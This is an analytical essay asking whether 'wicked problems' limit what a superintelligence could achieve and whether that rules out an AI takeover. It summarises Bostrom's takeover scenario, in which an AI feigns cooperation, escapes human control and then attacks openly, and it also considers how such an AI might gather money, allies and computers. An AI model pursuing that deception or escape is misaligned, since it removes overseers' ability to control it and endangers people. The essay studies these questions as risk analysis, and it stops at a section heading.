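# Whether superintelligence can solve wicked policy problems, and what that implies for AI takeover

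## What are wicked problems, and why would they matter to an AI takeover?

A wicked problem is a social problem, such as crime or poverty, that has no agreed definition, no point at which anyone can call it finished, and no final test of whether a solution worked. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, gave the idea its standard form in 1973, when both were professors at Berkeley. The term is now common in public policy. The idea also matters to a newer dispute over whether an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human could take control of the world from people. One argument sceptics make against this is roughly that conquering or running a society is a wicked problem, that cleverness does not solve wicked problems, and that even a very clever machine would therefore get stuck.

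### How planners came to the idea

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) tries to explain why the planning profession had become unpopular despite a record that looked excellent. American planners and engineers had paved the streets, piped clean water into nearly every building, laid sewers, and built schools and hospitals in almost every district. Those jobs were large and expensive, but hardly anyone disputed what the problem was or what would count as solving it.

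By the late 1960s the same professions were meeting protest almost everywhere they worked. People objected to freeway routes, urban renewal schemes that cleared their neighbourhoods, schools, welfare agencies and the way the police enforced the law. Rittel and Webber presented the first version of their paper in Boston in December 1969, to a panel on the policy sciences at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They argued that planners had already dealt with the problems people agreed on, and that efficiency could no longer settle much about the remaining ones, such as poverty and crime, because the public had begun to ask who gained and who lost.

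Planners had also borrowed a picture of their work from science and engineering, in which one states the problem, gathers the facts and works out the best answer. The two authors thought this picture fitted only what they called tame problems, such as finding checkmate in five moves, solving an equation or working out the structure of an unknown compound. People working on these problems know what the task is and can tell when it is done. A tame problem can still be hard. Mathematicians may fail to prove a conjecture for a century, but the problem is tame because they all agree on what a proof would have to show.

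By "wicked", Rittel and Webber meant something like "malignant" or "tricky", without suggesting that anyone involved was evil. They concluded that a society with many competing values has no indisputable public good and no objective definition of fairness, so its social problems have no definitive and objective answers.

### The ten properties

The paper lists ten properties of wicked problems. Street crime, an example the authors use more than once, can illustrate all of them.

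1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The trouble with street crime might be the number of muggings, or the fear that keeps people indoors, or the conduct of the police. What a planner needs to know depends on the remedy the planner already has in mind: someone who wants more patrols will ask for maps of robberies, and someone who wants youth clubs will ask about schools and jobs.
2. It has no stopping rule. A city never finishes with crime. The planner stops when the money, the time or the patience runs out.
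3. Solutions are good or bad, and never true or false. Shopkeepers may think a curfew for teenagers good and parents may think it bad, and neither group is making a mistake that a third party could correct.
4. No immediate or ultimate test of a solution exists. Robberies may fall in the year after a crackdown, while the effects on the children of the men it sent to prison go on for decades and may outweigh the gain. All the consequences are never in.
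5. Every attempt counts, because nobody can try a solution and then take it back. A city cannot imprison a large part of a generation, note the result and start again. The authors' own example is a freeway, which no one can build just to see how it works.
6. There is no complete list of possible solutions. For street crime the authors suggest disarming the police, as in England, repealing the laws that make certain acts crimes, and giving free loot to would-be thieves. Some of these are absurd on purpose. Only judgement decides which ideas deserve a place on the list.
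7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. A programme that calmed one city may fail in the next because of some difference that nobody thought to record, such as whether residents trust the police enough to talk to them.
8. Every wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another problem. Crime may be a symptom of poverty, or of missing opportunities, or of moral decay, and each of those has causes of its own.
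9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. Too few police, too many guns and bad laws are all available as explanations of street crime, and each points to a different budget.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong. A scientist whose hypothesis fails has done nothing blameworthy. A police chief with a mistaken theory of crime has hurt people who never agreed to take part in a test of it.

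The ten criteria overlap a good deal. Some readers have proposed reducing them to four or five, but Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* argues that the ten are better read as separate frustrations the authors had met in their work. Critics have also doubted that the line between tame and wicked problems is as sharp as the paper makes it. For the question of AI, a coarser grouping is useful. Levine (2026), in *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?*, traces wickedness to three sources. The first is the difficulty of knowing enough about something as particular and entangled as one city's school system. The second is that policy involves moral choices about what should happen, as well as predictions about what would. The third is legitimacy, the accepted right of a person or body to decide for others. More intelligence might help a great deal with one of these and hardly at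 all with another.

Levine, a professor of public affairs at Tufts University, also points to Rittel and Webber's 1973 description of the planning system that many of their contemporaries hoped for. It would be a continuous process of governance that searches out goals, forecasts changes, simulates alternative actions, monitors the results and corrects its own errors. Levine remarks that many people now imagine AI working this way. Rittel and Webber called the system unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable.

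### Superintelligence, takeover and decisive strategic advantage

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this kind of definition standard with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses nearly the same one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) records a stricter usage, in which the AI must surpass the combined intelligence of humanity.

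The words "virtually all" matter because AI abilities have tended to arrive unevenly. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of models in 2024 that could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A machine that was brilliant at physics but hopeless at politics would not be a superintelligence. By definition, a superintelligence is better at politics than the best politician and better at war than the best general. But the definition does not settle how much better than the best politician it is possible to be, and much of the disagreement is about that.

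In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. People usually worry about takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk as AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The paper lists human takeover, by whoever controls a superintelligence, as a separate risk. Amadori and colleagues found that experts describe a wide range of routes to an AI takeover, from a single system that cooperates for a while and then suddenly turns hostile, to AI slowly replacing people in one economic, political and social role after another.

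Decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could be an AI, or a state or company that controls one. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the advantage is relative to the holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, or threatening to, since a ruler may also need to be safe from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

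### What Bostrom's book assumes about strategy and persuasion

Bostrom's sixth chapter asks which abilities an AI would need in order to take control of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book in 2014, summarises his answer in *Superintelligence 8*. He names six "cognitive superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, with which the AI improves its own intelligence
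- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning the money that the rest of the plan requires

An AI would not need to start with all six skills. Bostrom expects that a system with some narrow skills could use them to acquire others. For example, one that was very good at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked. His example of a takeover has four stages. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence rises steeply. Third, it prepares in secret by forming a robust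 long-term plan, pretending to be cooperative and, if necessary, escaping human control. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing its human opponents.

The last two stages depend heavily on strategizing and social manipulation, the abilities that require an AI to deal with people who disagree with it and with each other. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. By definition, then, an AI with the strategizing superpower can out-plan everyone else combined. A sceptic can still dispute whether any amount of intelligence would bring a system to that level.

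Sceptics of the book have questioned both how fast machine intelligence would grow and how much power it would bring. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely admiring review, collects three doubts about whether machine intelligence would grow as sharply as Bostrom describes. The economist Robin Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules, with no single place at which to improve them all, so one project could hardly race ahead of the whole world. Grace questioned Bostrom's "crossover point", when an AI takes over from its developers as the main source of its own improvement and progress might speed up sharply. She found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology, a rough measure of effort, is strongly linked to how fast it then improves. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested at the time that machines might run into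 a wall of growing complexity, one that human minds may face too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, questioned whether a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with that of a man to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

Like Davis's complaint, the argument from wicked problems starts from the assumption that a superintelligence could exist and concerns what its intelligence would enable it to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes solving technical problems from acting effectively when other agents respond, and says that anyone who describes an AI adapting successfully to human resistance should explain why it would have that ability. The paper adds that an AI could do great damage without this ability,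 since an error can have large consequences without any planning against people.

### The wickedness objection

No single author has set out the whole of what may be called the wickedness objection. Put together from several writers, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Taking power over humanity, or keeping it, involves wicked problems.
2. Greater intelligence does not solve wicked problems.
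3. So a superintelligence would lack a decisive strategic advantage.

The argument also needs two steps that usually go unstated. "Involves" in the first premise has to mean that the AI cannot succeed without solving the wicked problems it meets. And the conclusion rules out an AI takeover only if a takeover requires a decisive strategic advantage.

The second premise has the most explicit support in print, nearly all of it from people thinking about government. In Reason's *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work*, the economist Arnold Kling argues that some social problems will remain wicked however far computer science advances. His reasons are close to the 1973 ones. These problems have many causes and complex interdependencies, and there is no way to test every plausible combination of measures. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*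 (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that planners with AI would face the same obstacle as planners without it, because nobody can collect enough data for accurate predictions. Levine's view fits the premise less neatly. He thinks AI systems could well produce answers to wicked problems, and he worries that people would accept them.

Support for the first premise has to come from elsewhere, although Kling does count international relations among the classic wicked problems, and a would-be conqueror can hardly avoid those. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel supposes, for the sake of argument, a machine a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on. He says an ordinary chess player will beat it if it has only a king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks delaying its start by 30 seconds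 would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent starts with whatever it has and must subdue every nation without dying. He concludes that no strategy wins it reliably because of chaos, scarce data and the size of the other side, though he does not use the word "wicked". The computer scientists Barak and Edelman share some of this outlook in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They doubt that an AI would win by seeing many moves further ahead than everyone else, but say they are more confident that such points get too little attention than that they are right.

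These writers make stronger and weaker versions of the objection. In the strong version, intelligence is no real help with the wicked problems an AI would have to solve to gain world power, so takeover is impossible. Hoel comes closest to this, since he calls it absurd to think that any lone entity could win a war against humanity. In the weak version, intelligence helps with these problems, but less than it helps with chess or chemistry, so a takeover would be slower or less certain than Bostrom's story suggests.

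*The hard problems for superintelligence*, an essay published on Substack, is a good example of the weak version. It names four kinds of problem on which an advanced AI might make little progress: getting rival parties to coordinate, changing habits, changing values, and persuading people to give up privileges. An AI may find it easier to discover a new drug than to get patients to take the one they already have. The essay recalls podcast host Nathan Labenz asking another host, Liron Shapira, whether a superintelligence could have changed the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election. Shapira answered that of course it could. The essay replies that this is true of an all-powerful machine but much less obvious for one that resembles a Greek god, immensely strong but still capable of being outwitted or unlucky. It makes a large exception for AI that becomes superhuman at persuasion and manipulation,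 which might be able to solve even these four kinds of problem.

If the strong version is right, we don't need to worry about AI takeover. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad camp that already expects something like this, in which AI replaces a great deal of human work but never allows one actor to prevail over all the others. The weak version only changes the likelihood and timing of a takeover, and someone would still have to estimate by how much.

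Kling, Sunstein and Levine write about solving policy problems for people, while Hoel writes about gaining power over them. For example, a mayor who wants less street crime has to reduce it in a way the residents can live with, but a gang that wants to control the same streets does not have to satisfy them. The first premise therefore needs an argument that gaining power over people is also a wicked problem.

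## Which features of a wicked problem would greater intelligence remove?

The ten properties describe at least three kinds of trouble, and a better thinker would get a different amount of relief from each. One workable sorting is:

- Lack of knowledge or search. Nobody has a definitive statement of the problem, a complete list of solutions or a rule for when to stop looking. The problem is unique, it may be a symptom of another problem, and people can explain it in several ways.
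- Conflict over values and standing. Solutions are good or bad and never true or false, and the planner has no right to be wrong.
- Irreversible action. Every attempt counts, and no test is immediate or final, because the consequences keep arriving for decades.

Levine divides the properties in a similar way, into knowledge, moral choice and legitimacy, but he treats irreversibility as part of the planner's responsibility to other people. Irreversibility probably deserves its own group, because even a planner whom everyone trusts and agrees with cannot undo the ten years residents spent beside a badly placed freeway. Some properties also belong to two groups. For example, people disagree about what the problem of street crime is partly because they lack facts and partly because they want different things.

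### What a far better thinker would gain

Greater intelligence would help mostly through wider knowledge and a better search for solutions. A superintelligence could read every published evaluation of every crime programme, notice similarities between cities that local officials had missed, and propose measures nobody has thought of. Levine wonders whether a large language model could model much of society at once, including school systems.

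Uniqueness also seems to be less of an obstacle than Rittel and Webber claimed. In *De lömska lömska problemen*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) reply that every patient is unique too, and medicine works because patients have enough in common. San Francisco could not build a subway from another city's drawings, as Rittel and Webber said, but its engineers could still learn a good deal from that city's subway.

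Intelligence alone would not supply a fact that nobody recorded, or one that somebody has a reason to hide. Some disputes also continue when facts are plentiful. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, three debates in which scientific knowledge is central, and argues that more information alone is unlikely to resolve them.

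Greater intelligence would help only a little with conflicts over values. Suppose shopkeepers want an evening curfew for teenagers to reduce theft, and parents oppose it. A good analyst might discover that most of the thefts happen in the afternoon, so the curfew would not prevent most of them, or might think of a bargain that both sides prefer. But some shopkeepers and parents would still disagree even if they knew all the facts, and being right would not give the analyst the authority to impose an answer.

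Greater intelligence would reduce the risk of irreversible mistakes, because a better thinker would make better first attempts and could favour measures that a city can easily drop. But even a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours would have to wait twenty years to see how the children of this year's prisoners turn out, unless it could predict the outcome. Arrhenius and Roussos think Rittel and Webber also exaggerated how irreversible policies are. They say that a city can correct a badly built freeway, and that economists now test social policies in field experiments, work for which Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics. They concede that a trial's results are hard to apply to a new population.

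### Is "wicked" a useful category?

This section has so far taken the 1973 list at face value, which Arrhenius and Roussos think nobody should do. By their count, about 2,000 articles have "wicked problems" in the title and more than 90,000 use the phrase somewhere. They object to the list's picture of science, which they consider a caricature of engineering. Plenty of natural science also lacks a clear problem statement or test of success. The way researchers model climate sensitivity, roughly how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles, has later moral and political consequences, even though it looks like a technical quantity.

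They also find the list vague. People stop work on even trivial problems for lack of time or money, and every action has consequences that spread without limit. It is also unclear whether a problem needs all ten properties or only some to count as wicked. In an English summary, *The wicked, wicked problems*, they call "wicked" a dramatic label without clear conditions for its use.

Scholars disagree widely about how many problems count as wicked. The systems theorist C. West Churchman, who heard an early presentation of the idea, joked that the only exceptions might be in places of play, such as nursery schools and universities. According to *What's so wicked about wicked problems?* (2019), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, the political scientist B. Guy Peters argues that few of the problems governments face are wicked in the full sense, though ordinary ones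 share some of the features.

Turnbull and Hoppe's *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018) rejects the concept of a wicked problem and replaces it with "problematicity", which can be higher or lower and depends mainly on the political distance between the people looking into a problem. Their later paper, *The politicality of problem structuring*, cites Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the study of organisations. Simon argued in 1973 that most problems start out ill-structured, and that the well-structured ones are usually old ill-structured problems that professionals have broken down and refined over a long time. If he was right, people make many problems tame by thinking hard about them, and a better thinker could presumably tame more. Hoppe and Turnbull warn, though, that a problem keeps its structure only while a dominant group defines it that way, and that powerful people can pass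 off an unsettled problem as a settled one.

Other writers keep the term "wicked" but treat it as a matter of degree. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, use a grid with two axes to sort problems into nine types, from tame to very wicked. The first axis is whether decision-makers know both the problem and its solution, only the problem, or neither. The second is whether the people involved share their knowledge and interests, have knowledge scattered among them, or are divided on both. ANZSOG's 2021 summary of the paper lists six conditions that make a problem more wicked, including knowledge that nobody could obtain and parties so powerful that they overwhelm the rest.

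ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) describes a newer scheme, by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco, that separates how complex a system is from how much the people with a stake in it disagree. In its examples from the COVID-19 pandemic, allocating hospital resources was complex but fairly uncontroversial, while rules on remote work were simpler and more contested. A superintelligence would probably help much more with allocating hospital resources than with resolving the disagreement over remote work.

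The best defence of the concept gives up on the list and goes back to the argument underneath it. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas*, point out that the 1973 paper ends with three dilemmas of planning, which later writers have mostly ignored:

1. No theory of the good of society is acceptable to the whole of society.
2. Wickedness is intrinsic, so better planning methods cannot take it away.
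3. The pursuit of equality conflicts with the existence of many groups who want different things.

Pesch and Vermaas conclude that administrators should treat public opposition as a chance to learn, rather than keep hoping for a method that will make it unnecessary. A related defence, *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems*, holds that wicked and tame problems differ in kind rather than degree. It attributes wickedness to how people perceive and respond to a problem, so the same subject could be wicked in one setting and tame in another.

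The defence seems right about values but weaker elsewhere. Field experiments and better data have plainly filled some gaps in knowledge, so the second dilemma is hard to maintain there. But a city can't use an experiment to decide how much fear among shopkeepers to accept in exchange for more freedom for teenagers. Arrhenius and Roussos accept that many social problems involve disagreements over values, and they would welcome an explicit mention of political disagreement, which the original ten features leave out.

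### What the objection loses if wickedness has degrees

The strong version of the wickedness objection depends on a sharp boundary between problems where intelligence is useful and problems where it is useless. But if wickedness has degrees and results partly from a lack of knowledge, a superintelligence could make many problems less wicked without making any of them tame.

"Wicked" also has to mean the same thing in the premise that taking power is a wicked problem and the premise that greater intelligence can't solve wicked problems. On Churchman's broad reading, almost every social problem is wicked, including winning an election, running a large company and occupying a country, so it is easy to grant that taking power is too. But people do win elections and run companies, and some are much better at it than others, so it is hard to maintain that ability makes no difference. On Peters's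 narrow reading, greater intelligence may well not help with a wicked problem, but very few problems qualify, and someone has to show that taking power is one of them.

The word "solve" is also a problem. Alford and Head call solving wicked problems an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and propose judging policies by whether they make progress. Head (2022), in *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems*, likewise recommends managing such problems better. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, take a similar view of the problems AI itself raises, and hope for partial solutions to more precisely defined versions of them. If progress is the right standard for a government, it is also the right one for an AI seeking power, which would need only enough progress to get past whoever opposed it. That leaves the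 weak version of the objection, which requires an estimate of how much extra intelligence would help at each step of a takeover.

### When is it worth searching further?

A wicked problem has no stopping rule, but in practice any agent can set one by deciding what counts as good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard. Simon called this "satisficing". The forum post *Wicked Problems* gives the example of someone who can't say how much money would be enough, but can decide to earn the next ten million dollars and then think again. A commenter asked how anyone could set such a rule when people disagree about what the problem is. That objection is fair for a city council, but much weaker for a single agent with its own goal, which needs nobody's consent to its threshold.

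So the lack of a stopping rule doesn't prevent anyone from acting, but it matters how much further search would improve the answer. As a simple model, suppose the true values of possible programmes against street crime are normally distributed, and a planner picks the best of a random sample. The best of 1,000 options is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above. Searching a thousand times as many options improves the result by only about half, because the expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options.

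That planner judges every option perfectly. A real one has estimates, which correlate with true value to some degree *r*, where 1 means perfect judgement and 0 means guessing. If scores and true values together follow a normal distribution, then

expected true gain = *r* × expected maximum score

with both measured in standard deviations. When the judge's errors vary as much as the true values do, *r* is about 0.71. The true gains then fall to about 2.3 for 1,000 options and 3.4 for a million. The table gives the gain for other cases.

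| Options searched | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.71 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

For example, if the average programme has no effect on robberies and one standard deviation is a cut of 10 percentage points, the planner with *r* = 0.71 would cut robberies by about 23% when choosing from 1,000 programmes and by about 34% when choosing from a million. A planner with perfect judgement would cut them by 32% when choosing from only 1,000, nearly as much as the first planner achieves with a million.

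When judgement is poor, improving it helps more than almost any amount of extra search. A planner with *r* = 0.2 who considers a billion options gains 1.2 standard deviations, while one with *r* = 0.4 gains 1.3 from only 1,000 options. Judgement may well be poor in social policy, because results come late and people disagree about how to interpret them. A superintelligence would therefore gain little there by merely producing more ideas. It would gain much more if it could tell good ideas from bad ones, but how well it could do so depends on its data and on how predictable people are.

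The bell curve assumption favours the sceptic. If a few options are far better than the rest, as a new technology sometimes is, a long search is much more useful than the table suggests.

The model also depends on everyone meaning the same thing by "true value". Suppose the planner judges perfectly by the shopkeepers' standard, and the parents' standard correlates with it at 0.71. Choosing the best of 1,000 programmes gives the shopkeepers a gain of 3.2 standard deviations and the parents 2.3. If the two standards are unrelated, the parents gain nothing on average, however long the search lasts. Greater intelligence would change that only if the planner used it to look for compromises or to change people's minds. An AI that cared only about its own goal would have just one standard to meet.

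### Limits that intelligence might get around

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers a more general way to think about this. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input helps only until another runs short. An air force that is out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He proposes asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and how soon? He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. His guess at what holds intelligence back has five items:

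- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and people reply at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
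- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow down things that work technically, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many reliable transistors per square centimetre.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at the start. Over time, intelligence finds ways around some of them, though not around the laws of physics. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they once could learn only from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator to get missing data, or help reform the clinical trial system.

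His evidence comes mainly from biology, where he thinks more and better researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast. A few people make a large share of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. It would be hard to check for the same patterns in crime policy, because people don't agree on which programmes were the breakthroughs.

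Constraints from humans are the limit that matters most for takeover. Amodei has in mind an aligned AI that accepts these constraints and, he writes, would not want to break laws or harm people. He leaves the unaligned case to the discussion of risk. An AI that ignored the law would still have to deal with people who refused to cooperate or fought back, but it would not have to wait for permission. This limit would therefore be looser for it than for a well-behaved adviser to a government.

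Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put the idea of limiting inputs into an economic model. They divide production into a physical part *P*, such as machines, teachers and classrooms, and an intelligence part *I*, which covers anything people or computers can do virtually. Total output is

*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *τ* sets the importance of the physical part and *ρ* says how easily one part can replace the other. Everything turns on the sign of *ρ*. If it is negative, the two are complements, meaning that each needs the other. Take *ρ* = −1, *τ* = 0.5 and *P* = 1. Output is then 1 when *I* is 1, about 1.8 when *I* is 10, and never reaches 2 however large *I* becomes. If *ρ* is between 0 and 1, the parts are substitutes and there is no ceiling. With *ρ* = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, raising *I* from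 1 to 100 raises output about thirtyfold.

The paper assumes complements in its baseline, using an estimate of how easily capital and labour replace each other in manufacturing. It offers several pieces of evidence that returns to intelligence level off. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise. A study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQ scores were too low. At its peak, information technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, though computing power was growing exponentially. In a 2024 US survey, generative AI saved 1.4% of working time across all workers.

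This evidence is consistent with saturation but doesn't establish it. The findings about people cover only the range of human ability, and the survey measured the chatbots of 2024, which were far from superintelligent. Kording and Marinescu also cite the falling yield of research per scientist, but yield could be falling because the remaining discoveries are harder. In that case, the decline would be little evidence of what a much better scientist would find.

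Even if the model is right, the ceiling need not be close. In the example with *ρ* = −1, someone who starts with *I* = 1 can at most double output, but someone who starts with *I* = 0.01 can raise it about a hundredfold before the lack of physical inputs stops them. To know how much a superintelligence would gain at politics, we would need to know how far below the ceiling the best politicians are now.

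The physical input can also change. Strictly speaking, returns to intelligence are what more intelligence adds while everything else stays the same, but Amodei's point about getting around limits is that everything else eventually changes. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, writing a persuasive message is intelligence work, and patrolling a street is physical work. An AI that persuaded or paid people to patrol streets for it would have more physical input, and therefore a higher ceiling on what it could achieve.

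## How far ahead can any mind predict a society?

To tell a good plan from a bad one, a planner has to predict what each would lead to. A superintelligence would presumably predict many things better than people can. But some subjects are hard for anyone to predict, and greater intelligence doesn't remove the error that comes from the subject itself. The clearest examples come from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow into large ones.

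### Small errors that grow

The weather is a chaotic system. A forecaster who measures today's temperature, wind and pressure almost perfectly still makes a small error *δ*, and while the error is small it grows exponentially. After a time *t* it is about *δe*^(*λt*). The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some larger size *Δ*. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

*T* ≈ (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

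where

- *T* is the horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast stays useful
- *δ* is the error in the first measurement
- *Δ* is the largest error the forecaster can accept
- *λ* is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow
- ln is the natural logarithm

Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision, even huge improvements in measurement extend it only modestly. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides *δ* by 1,000 and adds ln(1,000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*, to the horizon. If errors double every two days, *λ* is about 0.35 per day, so the horizon grows by about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain is even smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones.

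Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue from this that even an unlimited mind would face low ceilings on some tasks. Beyond about ten days, today's weather simulations are less accurate than local climate averages. Better instruments would help a little, but quantum uncertainty guarantees some error at the scale of atoms, and chaos can enlarge this error to a visible size surprisingly quickly. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

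Societies are chaotic at most by analogy. The exponent *λ* is well defined only for a system with fixed rules and a state that someone could in principle measure. Nobody has equations of motion for a country or an agreed way to measure how far apart two of its states are, and its rules change as people learn, invent things and found new parties. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* adds that political predictions have no clear limit on which factors might matter, and that governments react to one another, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. So nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for a society, or prove that it has one.

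The analogy still holds to some extent. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and brought him within range of his assassin, and a world war followed within weeks. But societies also absorb most small disturbances. If a bus driver is ill, someone else drives the bus. Averages can also be predictable when details are not. A police chief can say roughly how many people will be robbed next July without knowing who they will be. Heninger and Johnson accept that forecasters can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, though in more complicated ones the statistics also drift unpredictably.

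### Acting without a long forecast

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that prediction is only one way to cope with an unpredictable world. People deal with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. Pinball is chaotic too, and a good player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. One reader wrote that a capable AI would choose a plan that does not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

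The horizon formula shows why this can work. An agent that can measure again and correct its course every week only needs forecasts that are accurate a week ahead. Some resources are also useful in almost any future, so an AI that wanted power could collect money, allies and computers without knowing who would win the next election.

Another reader went further and called chaotic systems "steerable", because a weak push at the right moment can have a large effect later. That is true in principle, but the agent has to know the system very precisely and keep pushing. Other people who watch and push back may cancel the effect with much less intelligence than the agent needed to plan it.

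Flexible plans also have to include some steps that can't be corrected. If an AI openly attacks a government and a general then behaves unexpectedly, the AI can't take the attack back. So unpredictability would hamper it most when its whole plan depended on one irreversible move, such as the shift from secret preparation to open action in Bostrom's story. Even then, the AI could wait until the outcome looked fairly clear.

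### Does intelligence matter less at longer range?

Barak and Edelman make a broader argument that does not need the mathematics of chaos, and their 2022 essay uses "chaotic" only informally. They claim that greater skill at processing information improves forecasts less as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster's error grows with the horizon, then levels off once even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule, such as "expect the average for the season". They see the same pattern in economic forecasts. They also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who advises forecasters to skip the questions that a rule of thumb can answer and the ones that nobody can answer, and to concentrate on the "Goldilocks zone" between them.

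Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They also think an AI with long-term goals would face people who had AI help, rather than the unaided people usually imagined. Similarly, a company run entirely by AI might compete with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. If extra intelligence adds little to long-range strategy, the AI would have no great advantage over such opponents.

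The claim is partly right, but the horizon formula suggests that the forecasting horizon grows much more slowly than initial accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in political forecasts double every month. A human analyst starts with an error 100 times smaller than the largest acceptable one, and an AI starts with an error 1,000 times smaller than the analyst's. The analyst's horizon is then about 6.6 months and the AI's about 16.6 months.

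| Distance of forecast | Human analyst | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | useful | useful |
| 12 months | useless | useful |
| 24 months | useless | useless |

The AI's forecasting advantage grows as it looks further ahead, then disappears. How far Tetlock's zone extends depends on who is forecasting. A strategist who could see ten months further ahead than every rival would have a very large advantage, even if they could predict nothing two years out. Nobody has measured these limits for politics, so we can't conclude from this argument that the AI's advantage disappears before it matters.

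The argument also treats a strategy as one long forecast, although most strategists revise their plans as they go. A commenter on the essay pointed out that long plans are common in science too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. Mathematics is a tame problem, so the example is little evidence about politics, but it does show that people can reach a distant goal without predicting the route in detail. Barak and Edelman also offer some evidence about people, including that Swedish politicians and chief executives have lower average cognitive scores than doctors. Researchers have tested more directly how predictable people and societies are.

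### What happened when researchers tried to predict lives and trends

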